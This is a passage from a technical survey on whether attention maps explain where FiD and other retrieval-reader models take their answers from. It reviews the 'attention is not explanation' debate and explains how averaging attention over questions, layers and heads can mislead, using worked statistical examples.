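4. It does so through the reasoning that the question calls for, which here means taking in the statement that Lovelace was born in London.

An attention map shows only the first of the four, and what it shows depends on which layers, heads and answer tokens the researcher pooled. The other three need separate evidence.

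### What the decoder reads at the gold passage

*FACTUM* (2026), a study of false citations in generated text, separates two functions of an attention head. The query and key matrices determine how much weight each token gets, and the value and output matrices determine what information the head takes from those tokens. An attention map shows only the weights. Multiplying each weight by the length of the token's value vector discounts tokens that contribute little, but the length doesn't show what information the vector carries.

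Izacard and Grave's reader encodes each passage separately, so we can tell which passage the content comes from, but not which part of that passage's string. Attention to "1815" may retrieve the birthplace from the same sentence, or little more than the fact that the question asks for a place. The encoder could also add knowledge stored in its parameters. Every string contains the question about Lovelace, so an encoder that learned her birthplace in training could add "London" to the vectors of a passage about a football club.

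Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, estimated how much this mixing matters in encoder-decoder models that transcribe or translate speech. They blanked out random parts of the audio 20,000 times and measured how much the probabilities of each output token changed, which gave a relevance score for each stretch of audio. They then did the same with the encoder's output vectors. Cross-attention, averaged over layers and heads, correlated at 0.49 to 0.63 with the relevance of the audio and at 0.52 to 0.75 with the relevance of the encoder's vectors. Papi and colleagues attribute the difference to mixing in the encoder.

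They also describe the second range as capturing 52% to 75% of the relevance, which overstates the match because these figures are correlations. Shared variation is usually measured by the square of the correlation, which gives 27% to 57%. So even when the comparison leaves the encoder out, the attention weights don't account for much of the variation in relevance. Speech models differ from FiD, and attention totals for whole passages may agree with relevance better than weights on short stretches of audio do. Still, these models have several layers and heads of cross-attention, as FiD does, while most research on whether attention explains a model's output used much simpler models.

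### The dispute over attention as explanation

A dispute arose in that research in 2019, when Jain and Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation*. They studied models with a recurrent encoder (a BiLSTM), which processes a text word by word in both directions, so that each word's vector can contain information about the whole text. A single attention layer averages the vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. Most of the tasks were classification, such as judging whether a film review is positive, but two datasets, CNN news articles and bAbI (short artificial stories), involved answering questions.

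Jain and Wallace argued that if attention explains a prediction, words with high attention weights should also matter by other measures. They measured the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as a word's vector changes, and the change in output when they left the word out. They compared the attention ranking of the words with the ranking from each measure using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders.

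| Dataset | Attention and gradient, recurrent encoder | Attention and gradient, encoder without mixing | Attention and leaving a word out, recurrent encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| bAbI, one supporting fact | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| bAbI, two supporting facts | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| bAbI, three supporting facts | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.31 |

A τ of 0.20 means the rankings agree on 60% of word pairs, where chance is 50%. Agreement was much better when the encoder processed each word alone, so mixing probably causes much of the disagreement. The encoders without mixing were also much worse at answering questions. Kendall's τ counts pairs of irrelevant words too, which may lower it artificially. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, but point out that the gradient and leave-one-out rankings generally agreed with each other much better, despite the same noise.

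Jain and Wallace also expected different weights to produce a different prediction. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times, then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative film review, the model attended strongly to "waste", but moving the attention to "was" gave the same prediction. They found such alternatives for many texts.

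The arithmetic of these models makes this less surprising. In a two-way classifier with one attention layer, the prediction is

$$\hat y = \sigma\Big(\sum_j \alpha_j z_j\Big),\qquad z_j = \theta\cdot h_j$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the weight on word $j$, $h_j$ its vector, $\theta$ the final layer's parameters and $\sigma$ a function that turns the sum into a probability. If mixing has made all the $z_j$ nearly equal, the sum hardly depends on the weights, because they add up to one. Even when the $z_j$ differ, many sets of weights give the same sum. With values of 2, 1 and 0, putting all the weight on the middle word gives 1, and so does splitting it equally between the other two.

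In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether a classifier with five or ten classes changed its decision. They intervened at the attention layer itself so that the test didn't depend on earlier processing by the encoder. Removing the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. But in at least 84% of the texts in each of four datasets, neither removal changed the decision, even though these models typically attended over ten or fewer sentences.

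They then removed items in order of attention weight until the decision changed, and did the same in order of gradient. In 10 of the 16 models with encoders, the decision changed after fewer removals in gradient order for more than half of the texts. Models without an encoder changed their decisions after far fewer removals, and in those models attention ranked the items about as well as gradients did or better. This again suggests that the encoder had spread the evidence over many vectors.

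Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the altered weights. A trained model computes its weights from the text, whereas Jain and Wallace had set them by hand, separately for each text. A second set of weights that gives the same prediction also doesn't show that the first set played no part in it. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests:

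- **Equal weights.** They trained models with all weights fixed as equal. On a news dataset, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Attention can't explain much where a model barely needs it, so they dropped that dataset and another like it. On hospital notes about diabetes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- **Random variation.** They trained the same model from several random starting points to see how much attention normally varies. For patients without diabetes it varied a great deal anyway, which makes the alternative weights found for those patients less striking.
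- **Reuse in a simpler model.** They supplied the learned weights to a model that processes each word alone.
- **A trained adversary.** They trained whole models to make the same predictions as the original with different attention. On all four remaining datasets they obtained models with clearly different attention and about the same accuracy, though the differences were smaller than those Jain and Wallace had found text by text.

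The reuse test gave these F1 scores:

| Weights supplied to the simpler model | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST (film reviews) | IMDb (film reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

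The original weights helped the simpler model on every dataset, so they pick out informative words. The adversary's weights did badly on all but one dataset. But these results don't show that the recurrent model relied on the same words. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that the trained adversaries are evidence against reading an attention map as the only true explanation of a prediction.

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone would use attention for this purpose at all. If a developer wants to know which input words mattered to a prediction, saliency methods are designed to measure that, and they usually follow the whole computation from input to output. One common method multiplies each word's vector $x_i$ by the gradient of the output $f_c$ for the answer in question:

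$$\text{saliency}_i = \nabla_{x_i} f_c(x)\cdot x_i$$

The multiplication matters because the gradient alone measures only sensitivity. If the output is $3x_1 + 100x_2$ and the inputs are 2 and 0, the output is far more sensitive to the second input, but all of its value comes from the first. The method takes one forward and one backward pass, so the small amount of compute attention needs is a weak argument for using it. Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that some saliency methods give unreliable results, that methods that erase words create unnatural inputs, and that no list of scores for single words can show how the words combine.

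### Which results carry over to readers

A FiD reader has 12 or more decoder layers with several heads each, and it writes text instead of choosing a class. But a head's output is still a weighted average, so one can work out when a passage affects it. If a passage has attention share $m$ in some head, the output before the final matrix is

$$O = m\,\bar v_p + (1-m)\,\bar v_r$$

where $\bar v_p$ is the weighted average of the passage's value vectors and $\bar v_r$ that of everything else. Without the passage, and with the same query, the output would be $\bar v_r$. The passage therefore changes the output by

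$$m\,(\bar v_p - \bar v_r)$$

A high share of attention has little effect if the passage supplies the same content as the rest of the input. This can easily happen in a recurrent classifier, because every vector may contain the gist of the whole text. In FiD it can happen within a passage, so shifting weight from "London" to "born" may change little. It's less likely between passages, because the encoder never mixes them. Moving weight from a passage about Lovelace's birth to one about a football club would replace the content. The early results are therefore a good reason to distrust single cells of a FiD map, but a weaker reason to distrust passage totals.

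The tasks also differ, since a film review expresses its opinion many times, whereas a question may have one supporting passage in a hundred. Question answering is more like the diabetes notes, where a few words are decisive. For patients predicted to have diabetes, Jain and Wallace found that changing the weights did change the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter also note that shuffling the weights had much more effect on CNN questions than on most of the classification tasks. Bastings and Filippova cite evidence that equal weights seriously damage translation. A FiD reader with equal weights would give a single gold passage among 100 only 1% of its attention, so it would probably do badly too.

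Other results are less favourable. Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, tested whether the vectors with the highest weights carry the most information about a model's output. This held best for additive attention, which computes its scores with a small neural network, and less well for dot-product attention, the kind T5 uses. They also found that the order of the weights is uninformative when the weights are close together, as they often are over thousands of passage tokens. Their models were again small and had one attention layer, so the ranking may differ in T5.

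The best positive evidence comes from *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), which presents AT2, a method that treats the weights of different heads as separate features and learns how to combine them to predict the effect of removing part of the input. AT2 matched the quality of earlier methods that need much more computation, so attention weights do contain information about which sources affect an answer. But AT2 had to learn from actual removals which heads are informative, so its success doesn't validate a plain average over heads.

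### Oh and Thorne's attention experiment

Oh and Thorne compared attention with the source of the answer for the helpful and harmful passages described earlier. As FiD received 20 passages one at a time, helpful passages turned a wrong answer right and harmful ones turned a right answer wrong. For the 1,091 questions with a harmful passage, they recorded which passage had the highest attention at the first answer token, averaged over layers and heads. They also looked for the passage that contained the new, wrong answer.

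| | Helpful passage | Harmful passage | Another passage or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the highest attention | 40.6% | 26.3% | 33.1% |
| Contained the changed answer | 13.6% | 67.7% | 18.7% |

The new answer usually came from a harmful passage, which contained it in 67.7% of cases, but a harmful passage received the most attention in only 26.3%. Even if those two groups overlapped as much as possible, in at least 41% of cases the new answer was in a harmful passage while another kind of passage received the most attention. In those cases, anyone who used the top passage on the attention map to trace the error would have looked in the wrong place.

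Part of the mismatch may come from when attention was measured. The reader answered 50.21% of the 8,757 development questions correctly with all 20 passages, but it had answered 58.11% correctly at some point as passages were added. The difference is about 692 questions that went from right to wrong, so all of them must be among the 1,091. On the other 399 or so, the reader had returned to the right answer by the twentieth passage. If Oh and Thorne measured attention with all 20 passages present, as their description suggests, more than a third of the attention maps come from questions the reader answered correctly, where high attention to a helpful passage is expected.

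The labels are another problem, because 51 of the 100 harmful cases that Oh and Thorne inspected had acceptable answers. Of these answers, 34 were another form of the accepted answer, 13 were a second correct answer and 4 depended on the date. For example, the dataset gives "2008" as the year a King Kong ride burned down. A passage labeled harmful led the reader to answer "June 1, 2008", so strong attention to that passage would have been appropriate. Among the 49 real errors, the wrong answer appeared in the harmful passage in 43 cases, in an earlier passage in 4 and in no passage in 2.

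Averaging may also hide the relevant heads. Akimoto and colleagues found that a base-sized FiD reader distinguishes passages mainly in layer 7 and later, so a few late heads could copy from the harmful passage even if it doesn't receive the highest average attention. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against using one averaged attention map to locate the source of an answer, but it provides less evidence about what a better choice of heads could reveal.

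In a second experiment, Oh and Thorne kept only the passages whose attention score exceeded a threshold and ran the reader again.

| Minimum attention score | None (all 20 passages) | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 50.21 | 49.5 | 49.11 | 48.30 | 47.55 | 46.59 |

Discarding passages with low attention scores lowered EM at every threshold. It should have raised EM if attention separated useful passages from harmful ones. Either the reader benefited from passages that received little attention, or the remaining passages included harmful ones whose influence grew. The loss is modest, but the procedure understates it because the reader received all 20 passages again when none passed the threshold.

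Like attention, a trained classifier can do badly at this task. Oh and Thorne also trained three language models to distinguish helpful from harmful passages using the question and the text. The first, RoBERTa, reached 76% accuracy, slightly below the 77% that calling every passage helpful would have scored. Misleading passages evidently look much like helpful ones.

### Four hard cases

A reader that learned Lovelace's birthplace in training may attend to the gold passage even though it would answer "London" without it. The attention map would look the same whether the passage contributed to the answer or only confirmed it. Some passage will also show the highest attention even when the answer appears in none of them. In one error that Oh and Thorne report, the reader answered that the first season of *Riverdale* had 21 episodes. The accepted answer is 13, and "21" appeared in none of the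 passages.

**The reader may attend to a distractor in order to reject it.** A passage about Lovelace's daughter shares many words with the question, so a reader may need to process much of it to determine that it is about someone else. FiD's encoder processes the question together with each passage, so the resulting vectors could carry a signal that the passage is irrelevant, and the decoder would have to attend to them to use that signal.

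Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show whether a token supports a prediction or counts against it. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) analyses a classifier with one attention layer mathematically and compares its attention weights with two saliency methods. In this classifier, a token adds $\alpha_t W_\ell v_t$ to a head's output score, where $\alpha_t$ is the token's attention weight, $v_t$ is its value vector and $W_\ell$ is the final layer. This term is positive if the token supports the prediction and negative if it counts against it. If $W_\ell v_t$ is zero, the token adds nothing to the score, however high its attention weight.

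Suppose a reader worked the same way and gave three passages these weights while scoring the answer "London":

| Passage | Attention share | $W_\ell \bar v_p$ | Contribution to the score for "London" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 0.30 | 4.0 | 1.20 |
| Distractor A | 0.50 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Distractor B | 0.20 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

Distractor A has the most attention but lowers the score, and the gold passage supplies all the support. Lopardo and colleagues warn that their formulas may not hold for a real reader model, which has many layers. But later layers can only add ways for a passage's attention weight and its effect to diverge. *Warranted Attention* (2026) makes the same point about attention in general, arguing that whether a contribution helps depends on the direction of its value vector, on the other items and on what the rest of the model does with the result.

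If two passages state the same fact and either is enough to answer the question, removing one may leave the answer unchanged, so neither would appear to matter in a leave-one-out test. Serrano and Smith offer a similar explanation for why many decisions did not change when they removed the highest attention weight: several sentences in a text about sport may each be enough to identify the topic. Shifting attention from one such passage to the other would also leave the answer unchanged, but this would not show that attention had no effect on the answer.

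FiD allows an exact calculation for identical copies. The encoder gives both copies the same vectors, so in the first cross-attention layer each head gives them the same weights. If a single copy had a share of $m$, two copies have a combined share of

$$\frac{2m}{1+m}$$

With $m = 0.30$, the combined share is 0.46, or 0.23 for each copy. Repeating the evidence therefore makes each copy look less important, although the two together get more of the attention. If a second gold passage has no label, the map understates the reader's attention to the evidence.

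**The reader attends to the right passage and misreads it.** One of Oh and Thorne's questions asks which teams would be relegated from the Premier League in 2016/17. The accepted answers are Middlesbrough, Sunderland and Hull City, but the reader changed its answer to Norwich City. A passage about the 2016–17 season lists Norwich among the clubs that the newly promoted teams had replaced, which were relegated a year earlier.

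The same passage names Middlesbrough and Hull City as two of the promoted teams. The string rule would therefore label it gold, although it doesn't mention which teams were relegated in 2017. A reader could take "Middlesbrough" from it and be scored as correct. The map would then show high attention on a passage labelled gold, and the passage would have affected the answer, but the reader would have reached the correct answer through wrong reasoning.

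Failures of this kind are common in models that read text or documents as images. *Magnifying What Matters* (2026) found that attention to the evidence rose sharply in the middle and late layers even when the model answered wrongly. In some models, this attention was slightly lower for wrong answers than for right ones, but still well above attention to the rest of the page. *MMLongCite* (2025) reports a related result for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that handles images and text. When the model attended to the evidence but cited it poorly, its accuracy dropped to 38.9%. Both papers conclude that attending to the evidence is necessary but not sufficient for a right answer. Their results are good evidence that it is not sufficient, but it is doubtful that it is necessary when a model can answer from parametric knowledge.

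With two-step questions, a model can attend to both gold passages without connecting them. A model asked for the birthplace of Lovelace's father might take "London" from the passage on Byron only because it is the only birthplace given. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) provides evidence that the connection matters. It used written instructions to direct models towards particular documents. Misleading instructions lowered performance on MuSiQue, whose questions form chains, but had little effect on NeoQA, whose questions draw on parallel pieces of evidence about events. An attention map could look equally good for both kinds of question.

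### What a map can support

A FiD map shows where the decoder's attention went, for example that relevant passages received 56% of the attention in layer 9 at the first answer token. It also identifies passages that may have influenced the answer, whether they helped or harmed it. To show that the reader took its answer from one of them, a researcher has to intervene, such as by removing the passage or changing its content.

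Low attention supports a firmer conclusion than high attention does. A passage's content reaches FiD's decoder only through cross-attention. If the passage's share $m$ is close to zero in every head, at every layer and for every answer token so far, then $m(\bar v_p - \bar v_r)$ is also close to zero, unless the passage's value vectors are exceptionally long. The passage then can't have had much effect on the answer. This argument fails for a decoder-only reader, because later documents and the model's own notes may carry the passage's content.

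An attention map averaged over heads isn't enough to show that a passage's share was low in every head. In a reader with 144 heads, a passage that receives all the attention of one head and none from the others has an average share of 0.7%. With 100 passages of equal length, that is below the uniform share of 1%, so a passage can have a low share on the averaged map even when one head attends only to it.

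## Averaging attention over questions

Researchers average attention over questions because a dataset has thousands of them and an attention map for one question is weak evidence. But the average can differ greatly from the model's attention on any particular question. It can hide the attention patterns of whole groups of questions, just as averaging over heads can hide a head that attends only to one passage.

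### What the average estimates

If the gold passage has attention share $m_i$ on question $i$, the average over $n$ questions and its standard error are

$$\bar m = \frac1n\sum_i m_i,\qquad \text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the shares. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a larger, unseen population. On that view, $\bar m$ estimates the expected share for a new question from the same source, and the standard error measures how precise the estimate is. Neither number describes how the shares are distributed.

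Suppose the gold passage receives a 0.90 share of the reader's attention on 60 questions and 0.05 on the other 40. The average share is 0.56, with a standard error of 0.042 and a 95% interval from 0.48 to 0.64, but no question has a share in that range. Collecting more questions of the same two kinds would only narrow the interval around 0.56. The reader gives the gold passage most of its attention on some questions and very little on the rest, but a researcher who saw only the average might conclude that the passage usually receives a modest majority.

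Averaging causes a similar problem in research on circuits, the sets of connections inside a model that carry out a task. Researchers usually find a circuit by averaging each connection's importance over many prompts. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) instead found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that tested whether GPT-2 small, a very small 2019 model, matched verbs to their subjects. The prompts used several sentence templates, and the circuits fell into two groups according to template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between groups. A circuit found by averaging over all the prompts would mix the two groups.

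Averages can also hide differences between readers. Akimoto and colleagues tested their FiD readers with one, two and three relevant passages among ten. The reader trained on one relevant passage scored 69.8, 82.9 and 88.6 EM, and the reader trained on two scored 65.0, 85.5 and 92.2. Their averages are nearly equal, at 80.4 and 80.9, but the first reader is 4.8 points better with one relevant passage and 3.6 points worse with three.

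### Ratios of averages

Researchers often report how many times as much attention the gold passage receives as a distractor. Here are two questions with 20 distractors each:

| | Gold | Each distractor | Gold ÷ distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 13.3 |
| Question 2 | 0.01 | 0.0495 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.205 | 0.03975 | 5.2 (ratio of the averages) |

The ratio of the averages suggests that the reader attends much more to gold passages, but on the second question the gold passage gets only a fifth as much attention as the average distractor. Gold shares can vary much more than distractor shares, so one question with a very high gold share can outweigh many with low ones. The gold passage can take 0.40 of the attention by itself, whereas 20 distractors that split nearly all of it get only about 0.05 each. With one question of the first kind and nine of the second, the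 ratio of the averages is still 1.03, although the average distractor gets more attention than the gold passage on nine of the ten questions.

The ratio that Wang and colleagues computed for RFiD comes from averaging over questions, so it doesn't show for how many questions the reader attended more to passages with the answer.

Averaging the ratios doesn't solve the problem. In the ten-question example, the average is 1.5, because 13.3 is much further above 1 than 0.20 is below it. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios treats "five times as much" and "a fifth as much" as equal and opposite, and converting that average back to a ratio gives 0.31. The median ratio is 0.20. Both are below 1, correctly indicating that the reader usually attends more to the distractors.

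### Maps that do not line up

A heat map averaged cell by cell assumes that each column means the same thing for every question. Suppose a reader always gives the gold passage half of its attention and splits the rest evenly among nine distractors, so that each gets 0.056. If the gold passage is equally likely to be in any of the ten positions, the average for every column is

$$0.1\times 0.50 + 0.9\times 0.056 = 0.10$$

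The averaged map is completely flat, as it would be for a reader with no preference at all.

The solution is to total each question's attention weights by passage, then arrange the columns by role, with the gold passage first. Berchansky and colleagues did this by putting the gold passage first in the input, which is harmless in FiD because passage order has no effect there. In a decoder-only reader, this would add any advantage of the first position to the gold passage's score, so it is better to vary the gold passage's position when running the model and rearrange the columns afterwards. When comparing models, each question's gold document should also be in the same position for all of them. Luo and colleagues ensured this by generating the positions from fixed random seeds.

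Even with the columns in order, attention shares from inputs of different sizes aren't comparable. A share of 0.20 equals the uniform share among five equally long passages but is ten times the uniform share among 50. Averaging the two gives 0.20, which hides the difference. Passages of unequal length cause the same problem. Dividing each share by that question's uniform share before averaging puts the questions on a common scale.

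The rows of the map have a different problem, because fewer answers reach the later token positions. Suppose 80 questions have two-token answers and a constant gold share of 0.70, while 20 questions have ten-token answers and a constant gold share of 0.30. The average is 0.62 for the first two tokens and 0.30 from the third token on. The reader's attention to the gold passage seems to fall after two tokens, although it didn't change on any question. If the software also counts the missing tokens of short answers as zeros, the average from the third token on drops to 0.06.

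This could account for part of the decline that Berchansky and colleagues found after about the twentieth token. If the gold passage helped least on the questions with the longest answers, the average would decline even if attention stayed constant within each answer. They set a minimum answer length for each dataset, and if they applied it in this analysis too, the average covers the same questions at every position up to that length. Printing the number of answers at each position, or redrawing the curve using only the answers that reach the last position shown, would help check this.

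### Pooling different kinds of question

If a reader attends differently on questions that it can answer from parametric knowledge, pooling them with the others can reverse a comparison.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the reader attends more to the gold passage when it answers correctly, and tests it on 100 questions that it can answer without passages and 100 that it can't.

| | Right answers | Gold share when right | Wrong answers | Gold share when wrong |
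|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable without passages | 90 | 0.30 | 10 | 0.20 |
| Not answerable without passages | 40 | 0.70 | 60 | 0.60 |
| All questions | 130 | 0.42 | 70 | 0.54 |

Within each group, the gold share is 0.10 higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Pooling the groups makes it 0.12 higher for wrong answers, because the two groups contribute different proportions of right and wrong answers. Most right answers come from questions the reader could answer without the passages, and on these it attends little to the gold passage whether its answer is right or wrong. Most wrong answers come from questions for which it had to search the passages. When the two groups are averaged with equal weight, the gold share is again higher for right answers, at 0.50 compared with 0.40 for wrong ones.

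Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. As *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025) points out, it involves only groups of different sizes, not a logical contradiction. The pooled figure can mislead even without a complete reversal. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) lists several variants, including Yule's association paradox, in which a relationship appears in the pooled data but in none of the groups. In the example, if right and wrong answers both had a share of 0.30 in the first group and 0.70 in the second, the pooled shares would be 0.42 for right answers and 0.64 for wrong ones. Correctness would seem strongly related to attention, although the two are unrelated within each group.

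Correctly answered questions can still differ in how the model used the documents. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) examined two-step questions that models answered correctly, and separated the cases where the model also answered the first step correctly from those where it didn't. It measured each document's contribution by erasing parts of the input, rather than by attention. In most settings, the first step's document contributed more when the model had failed the first step. An average over all the correct answers would have hidden this difference, and a high contribution from that document could easily have been mistaken for a sign of sound reasoning.

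Separating right from wrong answers has its own limitation, because attention may have influenced which answers were right, whereas it can't influence whether a question is answerable without passages. A higher gold share on right answers could mean that attention helped, or that some questions make it easy both to find the passage and to give the answer.

### Averaging over layers and heads as well

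Most averaged maps pool layers and heads as well as questions, which further weakens real differences. Akimoto and colleagues published the share of attention on relevant passages for each of 12 layers, already averaged over questions. The table compares their least selective reader, which was trained with three relevant passages in ten, with their most selective, which was trained with one in ten. The averages over layers are calculated from their figures.

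| Attention on relevant passages (%) | Least selective | Most selective | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 relevant, layer 9 | 47.4 | 56.3 | 8.9 |
| 3 of 10 relevant, mean of 12 layers | 38.2 | 41.7 | 3.5 |
| 3 of 60 relevant, layer 9 | 11.3 | 21.8 | 10.5 |
| 3 of 60 relevant, mean of 12 layers | 7.8 | 11.6 | 3.9 |

With ten passages, averaging over layers removes about 60% of the difference between the readers, mainly because the readers differ by less than 0.1 points on average in the first five layers. In layers 7 to 12, the average difference is 6.5 points.

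The losses from averaging over layers and over questions multiply. If the 60 questions with a gold share of 0.90 reach it in only one of 12 layers and have a share of 0.05 in the other eleven, their layer average is 0.12. Including the 40 questions with a share of 0.05 lowers the average to 0.09. With 20 equally long passages the uniform share is 0.05, so a reader that locates the gold passage almost perfectly on most questions would seem to prefer it only slightly.

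Heads add another source of dilution, as when sink heads with a fixed, equal share for every document hid the fall in gold attention among 10,000 documents. *Accelerating Benchmarking of Functional Connectivity Modeling via Structure-aware Core-set Selection* (2026), a paper on models of brain connectivity, proves a general version of this. It uses entropy, a measure of how widely attention is spread, which is zero when all the weight is on one item. The entropy of an average of heads is never less than the average of the heads' entropies:

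$$\mathcal H\Big(\frac1H\sum_h a_h\Big)\ \ge\ \frac1H\sum_h \mathcal H(a_h)$$

If each of 12 heads attends to a single, different passage, every head has an entropy of zero, but their average is spread evenly over the 12 passages and has an entropy of $\ln 12 = 2.48$, the maximum for 12 items. The entropy of an average is never lower than the average of the individual entropies, whether the average is over heads or questions. An averaged map is therefore poor evidence that a reader spreads its attention widely.

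### A single chosen question

Showing the attention map for a single question avoids all these problems, but it doesn't show how common the pattern is. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Distraction in Long-Context Language Models by Focused Learning*, trained Mistral-7B, a small decoder-only model, to represent a long input nearly the same way as that input with the distractors masked out. They then drew one test question at random, asking which Indian actor has won the most national awards, and gave the model ten documents with the gold one in the middle. The heat maps show attention scattered over the distractors after ordinary fine-tuning, but only on the gold document after their training.

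The contrast is dramatic, but the two models were almost equally accurate with ten documents, scoring 51.6 EM with ordinary fine-tuning and 52.4 with the new method. On the 500-question test, this 0.8-point difference is four questions, and its standard error is about three points if we treat the two scores as independent. The method helped more in longer contexts, with gains of 5.4 points at 30 documents and 3.4 at 50, so the heat map comes from the context size where it helped least.

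The map may not match the scores because the question is unusual. Or the model's attention may have improved on most questions without changing the answers, perhaps because the original model was already getting enough information from the gold document. One map isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. A pattern that appears in one randomly drawn question could, at the usual 95% confidence level, be present in as few as 5% of all questions.

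Choosing the example by hand would make it even weaker evidence. If a pattern occurs in only 1% of questions, a set of 500 has a 99.3% chance of containing at least one case to print. Examples are more informative when chosen by a rule, such as printing the questions at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of gold share.

### Studies that separate questions

Fu, Do and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionRetriever*, used attention to find relevant paragraphs in long documents and first examined which layers were best at it. They took questions from MuSiQue, which come already divided into simpler subquestions, each with its own gold paragraph. Three small decoder-only models read the paragraphs and the question. In each layer, a paragraph $p$ received the score

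$$\text{score}_p = \max_{t\in p,\ u\in q}\ \frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}A_{h,t,u}$$

This method averages the heads' attention weights for each pair of a paragraph token $t$ and a question token $u$, then takes the highest average as the paragraph's score. Fu and colleagues ranked the paragraphs by this score and plotted the gold paragraph's average rank separately for each layer and subquestion. They made separate plots for each type of question, defined by which subquestions depend on the answers to others.

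Only some layers ranked the gold paragraphs well, mostly in the second half of the model. Earlier layers tended to rank the paragraph for the first subquestion higher, while later layers tended to rank the paragraphs for dependent subquestions higher, as one would expect if the model finds Lovelace's father before it looks for his birthplace. An average over layers and subquestions would have shown only a mild preference for gold paragraphs. The evidence for this shift is less direct than the evidence that some layers rank gold paragraphs well, because Fu and colleagues inferred the shift from smooth curves fitted to the ranks.

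Using ranks also prevents a few questions with very high shares from dominating, as they did in the ratio of averages. But an average rank can hide two different groups of questions. An average of 5.5 could come from a gold paragraph that is always fifth or sixth, or one that is first on half the questions and tenth on the rest. Attention is also averaged across heads before the ranking, so a single good head may go unnoticed. In a separate test with documents of about 100,000 tokens, Fu and colleagues avoided this by counting the heads that gave their highest weight to an inserted sentence.

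They then tested the chosen layers on other datasets, which guards against layers that did well on MuSiQue by luck. On six sets of long documents, their system had an average F1 score of 0.528 when it scored sentences by attention alone and 0.448 when it used a conventional embedding model instead. They did not compare the chosen layers with an average of all layers, so it is unclear how much selecting layers helped.

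*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) studies a different task but gives a good example of how to compare right and wrong answers. Nguyen and Salim told models "I believe that X" and asked "Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is always yes, but models often answer no when X is false, apparently because they check whether X is true instead of answering the question. For false claims, Nguyen and Salim measured the share of the last prompt token's attention that fell on X.

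Longer claims have more tokens and can collect more attention, so a difference between right and wrong answers might come from length alone. To allow for this, they fitted a regression for each model:

$$\text{share}_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{wrong}_i + \beta_2\,\text{length}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\text{wrong}_i$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, $\text{length}_i$ is the number of tokens in the claim, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part the regression doesn't explain. The coefficient $\beta_1$ is the difference in attention between wrong and right answers for claims of equal length. The table gives results for five of the ten models.

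| Model | Share when right | Share when wrong | Difference | Difference at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 0.038 | 0.071 | 0.033 | 0.029 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.035 | 0.057 | 0.022 | 0.015 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.015 | 0.024 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Length explains about 30% of the difference for Qwen 3.5 27B and very little for Llama 3.1 8B. At equal length, the difference remains statistically significant in all ten models except Llama 3.2 3B. The models attended more to the claim when they answered wrongly, so a higher share of attention on the relevant text does not necessarily indicate a correct answer.

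The regression removes only the effect of length, and only if that effect is linear. Wrong answers may also involve more familiar or more obviously false claims, which could affect attention too. The shares are averages over all heads and layers, so the differences may be much larger in some heads or layers. For a question-answering model given several passages, the same regression could include the gold passage's length, the number of passages and whether the model can answer without them.

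### Reporting attention across questions

A histogram of the gold passage's share, with one value per question, would show the two groups behind the average of 0.56. Akimoto and colleagues' distributions for layer 9 have one value per passage, pooled over questions, so their long tail could come from a few questions or from many. The percentage of questions on which the gold passage receives more attention than every distractor is also useful, because it is easy to understand and no single question can distort it.

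The median is useful for ratios, which can become very large when distractors get almost no attention. If nine questions have a ratio of 2 and one has a ratio of 200, the mean is 21.8 and the median is 2. The histogram is still needed because the median can hide failures. In the example with 60 and 40 questions, the median share is 0.90 even though the reader missed the gold passage on 40 questions.

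Comparisons should be made within each question before averaging. When two readers answer the same questions, some questions are easier for both, and subtracting one reader's share from the other's removes that common variation. Miller gives the variance of the average difference as

$$\frac{\text{Var}(A)+\text{Var}(B)-2\,\text{Cov}(A,B)}{n}$$

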